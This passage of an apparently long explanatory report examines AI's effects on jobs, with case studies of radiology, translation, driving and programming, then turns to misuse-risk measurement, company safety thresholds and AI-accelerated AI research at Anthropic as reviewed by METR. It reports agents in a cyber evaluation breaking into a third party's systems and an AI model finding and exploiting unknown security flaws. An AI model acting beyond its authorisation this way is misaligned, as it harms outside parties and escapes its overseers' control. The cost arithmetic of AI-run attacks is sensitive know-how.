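Lift operator was the only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census that had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. This finding comes from a 2016 working paper by Bessen, described in Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*. Fox News reports that another 32 occupations had disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years, automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* gives boarding-house keepers as an example of lost demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolescence.

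The figure of one in 271 is a useful correction to a list of well-known lost occupations, but it understates how many jobs automation removed, because an occupation counts as surviving if anyone still works in it. America had more than 26,000 cinema projectionists in 1950, and by GOBankingRates' account only about a tenth remained in 2023, after cinemas had gone digital. Neither projectionists nor telephone operators count as eliminated. The census list also leaves out every occupation that had vanished before 1950. Classifying occupations by cause of loss also takes judgement. If a machine makes a service unnecessary, as the smartphone may be doing to the bank branch, the loss would be classified as lost demand or obsolescence rather than automation.

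People who write about automation rarely choose their examples at random. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that they often mention certain occupations in passing as examples of jobs affected by new technology. Lift operators are memorable because their job disappeared, and bank tellers because theirs unexpectedly survived. Writers seldom discuss occupations in which machines took over a fifth of the tasks and little else changed, although that may be the most common outcome.

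When a case study ends can matter as much as which occupation it covers. Hand-loom weavers in 1820, telephone operators in 1930 and bank tellers in 2010 were all more numerous than before the machines arrived, and a writer at the time could have cited them as proof that automation creates jobs. A fairer test would take every occupation that faced a new machine in a given period, whatever happened to it later, and follow them all for the same number of years.

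## Four occupations now: radiologists, translators, drivers and programmers

Like weavers and bank tellers, radiologists, translators, drivers and programmers are not a fair sample of occupations. Writers on AI picked them because AI can do striking things in each. But the outcomes cannot have influenced that choice, because they are not yet known. In late 2026 all four occupations still employ people, although some vehicles carry passengers with nobody at the wheel and European rules allow AI to clear some mammograms on its own.

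### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and adding, "It might be ten years". Both periods have passed.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow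 by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Gans, who heard Hinton speak, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read images better than radiologists from his advice to stop training them. Hinton said in 2025 that the prediction had been only about image analysis. The prediction supports the advice only if reading images is nearly the whole job and hospitals can leave it to AI. Radiologists also advise other physicians, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. For those scans AI does none of the work unaided, however good it is, so the number of radiologists is a poor measure of what AI can do.

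Demand also grew. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25% rise in radiology caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. If that figure counts all scans, and the number of radiologists grew by about 1% a year, each radiologist handled about 17% more scans. AI contributed to the growth by making scans cheaper and faster, but so did an aging population and wider health insurance coverage. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that AI has made radiologists more valuable through the focus effect.

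AI doesn't always save radiologists time. One company's software drafts the conclusions of reports, which its co-founder says saves close to an hour per shift. But Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it flags. He told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more accurate on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes a person wouldn't, so someone has to evaluate each of its decisions.

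### Mammograms with one reader, or none

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Swedish trial that used AI alongside radiologists to screen for breast cancer in about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

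| Result | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, since the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

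ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that an interim analysis found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. The work could have fallen by at most 50%, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. If all readings take equally long, a 44% reduction means an average of 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of two. The AI therefore achieved nearly all the reduction the design allowed, but the trial couldn't show what would happen without the remaining reader. Gommers said the results don't support replacing health professionals.

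Seven months later, in September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained a European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the rest. Vara says that around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but the AI won't classify all of those as clearly normal. If it cleared 70% alone and one radiologist read each of the others, radiologist readings per mammogram would fall from 2 to 0.3, or by 85%.

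The evidence for letting AI clear mammograms alone is thinner than the evidence for AI working with a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara's supporting study of 463,094 women in Germany tested AI as a support for two human readers. The radiologists also chose when to use it. Vara's software monitors each site's cancer detection rate and returns the site to full human reading if the rate moves outside set limits. This monitoring could reveal a general decline in accuracy, but it can't identify individual women whose cancer the AI missed. Whether screening programmes adopt the system will depend on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect any programme to do so immediately.

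### Translators and the inflection point

No law requires a person to check most translations, and customers can get them directly from an AI. On online freelance platforms, demand for work such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after language models arrived, according to the September 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Freelancers have to win each assignment separately, so they lose work as soon as hiring falls.

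Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, followed freelancers on one large platform from May 2022 to October 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared translators and web developers with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use. After the release, translators accepted 9% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less than the comparison suggested they would have without ChatGPT, while web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

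To explain the contrast, Qiao, Rui and Xiong propose that every occupation has an inflection point. Before AI reaches it, better AI raises workers' income, and afterwards better AI lowers it. In their model, AI makes each job cheaper for the freelancer to do but also leads some customers to do without the freelancer. If n identical freelancers compete,

jobs per freelancer = (S(a) − (1 − a) × c) / (b × (n + 1)),

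where a is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, c is the freelancer's cost per job without AI, S(a) is the highest price any customer would pay a freelancer, and b is how far the price falls with each extra job on offer. Freelancers gain from better AI as long as it reduces their costs by more than it reduces S.

Suppose there are nine freelancers, c is $60, b is $1, and S is $100 × (1 − a²), so customers leave slowly at first and then faster.

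| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest price a customer would pay | Freelancer's cost per job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $60 | 4.0 | $16 |
| 30% | $91 | $42 | 4.9 | $24 |
| 60% | $64 | $24 | 4.0 | $16 |
| 80% | $36 | $12 | 2.4 | $6 |
| 90% | $19 | $6 | 1.3 | $2 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |

The inflection point here is at 30%, long before AI can do the whole job. Profit falls gradually after that. Gains turn to losses because of the assumption that customers leave faster and faster. The model can't be used to find the inflection point in advance, so a freelancer would learn of it only when income started to fall.

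To test the idea, Qiao, Rui and Xiong compared the effects of the first ChatGPT and of GPT-4, released in March 2023, in 13 freelance markets. Some markets gained work both times, some lost work both times, and some gained and then lost. As the hypothesis predicts, no market lost work and then gained it. But only three markets lost work at first, so only those three could have contradicted the prediction. In the four markets that seemed to gain and then lose work, including financial planning and contract law, the later losses were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

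The earnings figures are also less precise than they look. In about four out of five months, the average freelancer had no job in their main field. Qiao, Rui and Xiong use the logarithm of earnings, which is undefined at zero, so they must have made an adjustment such as adding $1. With that adjustment, if eight freelancers in 100 went from earning nothing to earning $500 and the rest stayed the same, the estimated rise would be about 64%. The percentages therefore mostly reflect whether people found any work. When the comparison group is constructed differently, the translators' estimated loss is about 15% and the web developers' gain is 23%.

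The use of construction designers as the comparison group raises another doubt. Measured the same way, photographers accepted 24% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, although a text chatbot could hardly have helped them take pictures. Construction is sensitive to interest rates, which had been rising since March 2022. If construction designers were losing work for that reason, the comparison exaggerates web developers' gains and understates translators' losses, so the decline in translation is the more reliable finding. AI has improved a great deal since October 2023, and according to the model, that should have reduced translators' income further.

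### Driverless taxis and lorries

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff provide guidance when a car's software can't determine how to proceed. According to Imas and a co-author, companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics run driverless lorries commercially on a limited set of routes. The driver's role is gone on those trips, though other people still support the vehicle.

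Moving the person out of the vehicle greatly changes the economics. A safety driver behind the wheel is like a lift operator, because each vehicle needs one however little there is to do. A remote worker is more like a weaver who tends several looms, and can handle more vehicles as each one needs less attention. Like the calculation for looms, the table assumes that requests for help never overlap.

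| Arrangement | Attention per vehicle per hour | People on duty for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board | 60 minutes | 1,000 |
| Remote staff | 6 minutes | 100 |
| Remote staff | 1 minute | 17 |
| Remote staff | 6 seconds | 2 |

Real operators need more people than this, because several cars may need help at once and a car blocking a junction needs it immediately. They also need people to clean, charge and recover the vehicles. But in the second row, labour at the wheel falls by 90% even though the software still needs help for six minutes in every hour.

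About 3 million Americans drive lorries for a living, and many are in their fifties. Suppose 100,000 retire or leave each year, and firms add 20,000 driverless lorries a year that each do the work of two drivers. Firms could then cut 40,000 posts a year without dismissing anyone, by hiring 60,000 new drivers instead of 100,000. The number of drivers would fall by only 1.3% a year, but hiring would fall by 40%. Replacement can therefore happen through reduced hiring, which would first affect young people looking for work.

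### Programmers and young workers in exposed jobs

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how many programmers a firm needs. Code output per contributor at Anthropic rose eightfold (see the section on uplift). If people there still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would be writing seven-eighths of the code without having taken over any of the work they did before. Even the gain in speed is uncertain, as METR's developer trials showed.

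Payroll records measure jobs more directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from ADP, an American payroll company. It divides occupations into fifths by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The August 2026 update gives the following changes between November 2022 and June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment |
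|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Workers aged 35–49 in the two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other young workers' employment (89 compared with 110). In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

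This gap came from hiring rather than dismissals. The chance that a young worker would leave or lose a job fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, 30% of whom leave or outgrow the age group each year. If it cuts its annual intake from 30 to 26, it will have about 90 after four years. Similarly, farmers bred fewer colts and telephone companies hired fewer young operators well before the total numbers of horses and operators fell much.

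The pattern is similar without technology firms or computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the main cause, and the 19% doesn't measure what happened to programmers. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs. After ChatGPT's release, young software developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, though the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the faster rise may have come from firms hiring fewer of the lower-paid beginners.

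### Fewer hires or a weaker economy?

Interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and a weak economy tends to hurt people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly tested this explanation with payroll data. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

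| Adjustment | Gap between the most and least exposed fifths |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). One reason is that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may not capture how the latest rate increases affected office work.

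Education matters much more. Schools and universities worked badly during the pandemic, and if graduates are less well prepared, employers may hire fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, about 18 and 9 points, as a range.

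A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt exposed jobs more because many of them require a degree, so most of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. The timing is also ambiguous, because exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and 13 points of the 30-point decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. A return to normal can't explain the other 17 points, which came after the boom had been fully reversed.

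The best evidence for AI as a cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. Working with Claude had no clear relationship with young people's employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

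The pattern is weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The payroll data come from ADP clients that are larger than typical firms, and the analysis leaves out new businesses, where some of the missing beginners may have found work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1% on employment and pay, although that evidence is over a year old.

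Studies of freelance programming have produced conflicting results. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study in which demand for software and web projects fell by 21%, whereas Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that web developers gained. The two studies used different comparison groups, and neither covers the coding agents of 2026.

The data best support the conclusion that large American employers have cut the hiring of beginners in jobs exposed to AI, and that AI probably explains part of the cut. None of the data show programming being done without programmers. Payroll records also can't show whether AI now does the beginners' work, whether experienced colleagues do it with AI, or whether firms have stopped doing it.

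### The last human task

In radiology, the last human step for a scan is the final read, but if AI did all the reading, radiologists would still treat patients and advise colleagues. For translators, the last step depends on the customer. A drug company may pay someone to check every dosage in a leaflet, while a shop publishes the machine's text as it is. Programmers still decide what to build, review the result and answer for failures, and AI could take over any of these tasks first.

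Of the four occupations, only driving has a clear last task to automate. Most of the job is moving the vehicle safely from one place to another, and in long-haul freight other people already do the loading and planning. Once software can drive, the driver's remaining task is deciding what the vehicle should do when the software can't.

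## Misuse risk: help to people or unaided action

Employers who automate a role want AI that rarely fails. Someone who wants to cause harm may care much less about failure, and may lack skills that an employee already has. AI could supply those skills, or it could carry out an attack itself. Assessing the first risk requires measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person can do, and assessing the second requires measuring whether AI can complete an attack from start to finish.

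### While an attack still needs a person

If an attack needs a capable person, the danger depends on how many people are both willing and able:

expected successful attacks = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, and without AI one of them succeeds. If AI's advice raises the chance of success to four in 1,000, there will be four successes a year instead of one. A test of whether the AI can carry out the whole crime by itself would miss this increase if it can't.

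The usual ratio for uplift can also mislead here. An AI that halves the time an expert needs has an uplift of 2, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can do harm. For a novice who would have achieved nothing without AI, the ratio has no finite value. Studies of misuse therefore have to compare the share of people who succeed with and without AI, rather than their speed.

### When skill, time and accomplices stop being limits

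Once AI can carry out a whole attack, the number of attempts depends on the attacker's computing budget instead of the supply of skilled people. Suppose five specialists manage ten attacks a year, and an AI assistant triples that to 30. An AI working alone, at $50 per attempt and with a 2% success rate, would succeed 400 times for $1 million.

A 2% completion rate would be useless to most employers, because failures cost them too much (see the section on end-to-end completion). Attackers don't pay for the damage they cause, so a failure may cost them little. If a success brings in $5,000 and a failure costs $50, an attacker profits on average at any success rate above about 1%. However, failures may alert defenders, and 20,000 attempts could all fail because of the same blind spot.

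AI can also increase the danger by replacing only some of the people in a group. If each of ten accomplices independently has a 10% chance of going to the police, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If AI replaces nine of them, the chance falls to 10%, unless the AI refuses to help or its developer notices what is happening.

### How companies word their thresholds

AI companies publish frameworks that define capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The main ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The table summarises their main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks.

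| Threshold | What the AI can do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology, lower | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known kinds of weapon | Uplift |
| Anthropic, biology, higher | Stand in for a scarce specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Replacement of one role |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Uplift |
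| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | Either |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Mostly end-to-end completion |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | End-to-end completion |
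| Google, biology | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm | Uplift |
| Google, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm | Uplift |

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

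Anthropic's higher threshold describes a well-funded team that still needs people but no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This wording is fairly new. In 2025, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026), the threshold concerned substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Uplift also depends on what "without AI" means. OpenAI compares novices' abilities with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google's baseline has no generative AI. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each new model makes success 1.3 times as likely as the last one did, five releases make it 3.7 times as likely, even though no comparison between successive models looks alarming.

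Google's cyber threshold could cover an AI that attacks alone, because such an AI gives its user enormous uplift. But when the user supplies only the goal, a novice with the AI succeeds exactly as often as the AI alone. Testing the AI alone then gives the same result as a trial with novices and costs much less.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much AI helps people with laboratory biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

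Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions apart from safety training. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

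| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, completion of the core tasks. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

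The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. That count overstates the evidence, because people had to pass one step to reach the next, so an early lead carried forward. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success.

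The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old. Most participants' work predated even GPT-5, which the AI group could use only in the last two weeks.

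Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed specialists that same summer, classify such mid-study model changes as a problem specific to AI studies. They also warn that the people researchers can easily recruit may differ from those a decision is about. Hong's participants were paid by the hour and weren't allowed to study the subject at home. A determined attacker might work harder, but would also have to find the materials and laboratory that the trial provided.

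Other trials may not fill the gaps. Of the 16 studies that Paskov's interviewees discussed, six concerned biology, and the median study had 110 participants. Three of the 16 will probably remain unpublished for security or commercial reasons. Hong also co-wrote Paskov's paper, so it isn't a fully independent assessment of such trials.

### Why a null result gives weak reassurance

If every step of an attempt has to succeed, as in the O-ring model, AI can help greatly with most steps while few people complete the whole attempt. Suppose an attempt has ten independent steps, and a novice without AI has a 60% chance of passing each of the first nine and a 1% chance of passing the last.

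| AI's help | Chance of passing each of nine steps | Chance of passing the last step | Chance of complete success | Expected successes among 77 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.008 |
| Help with nine steps | 95% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| Help with all ten | 95% | 90% | 57% | 44 |

Help with nine steps makes complete success more than 60 times as likely. But in a group of 77 people with AI, there would be about a 61% chance that nobody would succeed, and the researchers would probably report no effect. Help with the last step would then raise the expected number of successes in that group from less than one to 44.

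A 60-fold increase might already matter if many thousands of people tried. A small trial can therefore find no effect even when there is a real risk now and removing a single obstacle would make it much larger. A null result is better evidence against a large effect when many people succeed without AI, because there are then enough successes to compare.

In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI explains that it treated the product as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A trial that can't rule out a doubling of the success rate contributes little to that argument.

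### Physical skill as a lasting obstacle

But the last obstacle may remain for a long time, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising rather than reading. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group came to see AI as less useful during the trial.

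Physical work also makes trial and error slow. Someone with an independent 10% chance of passing a step on each attempt has an 88% chance of passing it within 20. Twenty attempts might take minutes on a computer, but in a laboratory each one could take days and use up materials. If physical obstacles persist, uplift will remain the right measure of misuse risk in biology, and even large improvements in AI's answers may enable few additional people to do harm.

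The trial only partly supports this argument, because not all the obstacles were physical. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the novices without AI managed it. On another core task, part of the obstacle was that the models often made mistakes in analysis that needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems specialised in biology make far fewer such mistakes. Software could therefore remove some of the obstacles of 2025 without progress in robotics or hands-on teaching.

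Measuring help with each step separately, and watching the steps at which people still fail, would be more informative than averaging over all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, similarly advises companies to identify the stages of a cyberattack at which an attacker would need AI's help or gain most from it.

### Cyberattacks

Most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so AI can attempt every step itself and often gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked. Testers can also measure unaided performance without recruiting novices. METR's time horizon, for example, is based partly on cybersecurity tasks that AI agents attempt alone.

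OpenAI used such tests to decide that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether AI can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also combined previously unknown flaws into multi-step attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

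These results show unaided work on problems that would challenge human specialists. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the examples in OpenAI's announcement mainly concern browsers and an operating system. The tests also used a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than most customers get. The danger to the public depends on safeguards as much as on what the model can do. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

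OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it announced the model's release in its *Safety overview* (2026). The novice trial in biology lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended. On the same schedule, results from a trial of February's model would have appeared in October, when Astra was already on sale.

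Testing what AI can do alone is itself risky. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents running a cyber evaluation broke into a third party's systems. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve security. OpenAI now plans for harm from a model's own unauthorised actions as well as from malicious users. When no person is trying to do harm, there is no uplift to measure, so only tests of unaided action can show how much damage the model could cause.

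## AI research: acceleration before replacement

AI companies use AI to build better AI, and this work can speed up greatly while people still do part of it. Suppose AI cuts the time researchers need for their old work by 90%. By the basic uplift formula, they can do ten times as much, but the laboratory would still stop if they left, and AI would fail a test of whether it can do the whole job alone.

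Automating AI research could put researchers out of work, but it affects everyone else mainly by speeding up the research. Faster research brings forward every other AI ability, including those that make cyberattacks easier. Because this can happen before researchers are replaced, AI research is the role where a warning based on measuring replacement is most likely to come too late.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

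In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, separating the replacement of a role from the acceleration of the whole field. The first threshold was AI that could fully automate the work of entry-level researchers. The second was AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

The entry-level threshold soon became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy to describe AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers found this unclear, and in April the company explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities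 improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI helped much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

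Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, effective scale, which is their product, grew ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly during 2026. In its April assessment of its Mythos Preview model, quoted by Kwa, the company judged the acceleration to be "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI, and to be more in engineering than in research judgement. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing that model's identifiable gains to human research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a securities filing from early November.

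| Date | Anthropic's position on AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Well short of a doubling |
| August 2026, public report | Significant, but not yet a factor of 2 |
| August 2026, private report | Central estimate just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Early November 2026 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | The company has met the threshold |

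In the amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The words "observe or expect" in the policy allow this. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that observed progress had already crossed the threshold. Neither position implies that Anthropic could do without its researchers.

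### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

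METR also criticised the staff survey on which Anthropic partly relied, because the sample was too small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR already had reason to distrust such surveys after its 2025 trial with developers. METR recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would give earlier warning.

The August report covered models from mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR used one of the leading indicators in the report's private version to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

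The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so either description was numerically defensible. But readers of the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off, a conclusion with little support in Anthropic's private estimate.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its own estimate of the acceleration in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

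The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast its scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
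| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An error in the earlier scores would greatly change the measured acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the score at the end of the first year was 3 points too low, the true gains were 13 and 16 points, and the factor was only about 1.2.

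Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain when unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who track only released products would therefore have seen the acceleration later than Anthropic did.

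METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's capability update later that month showed that AI has improved less on open-ended work, so progress on the index may overstate progress in research.

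The public can't check the judgement about causes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and state which of them depended on redacted material. METR added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore discuss the estimate of 1.9 on its merits, but they mainly have to trust METR on the 80%.

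### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

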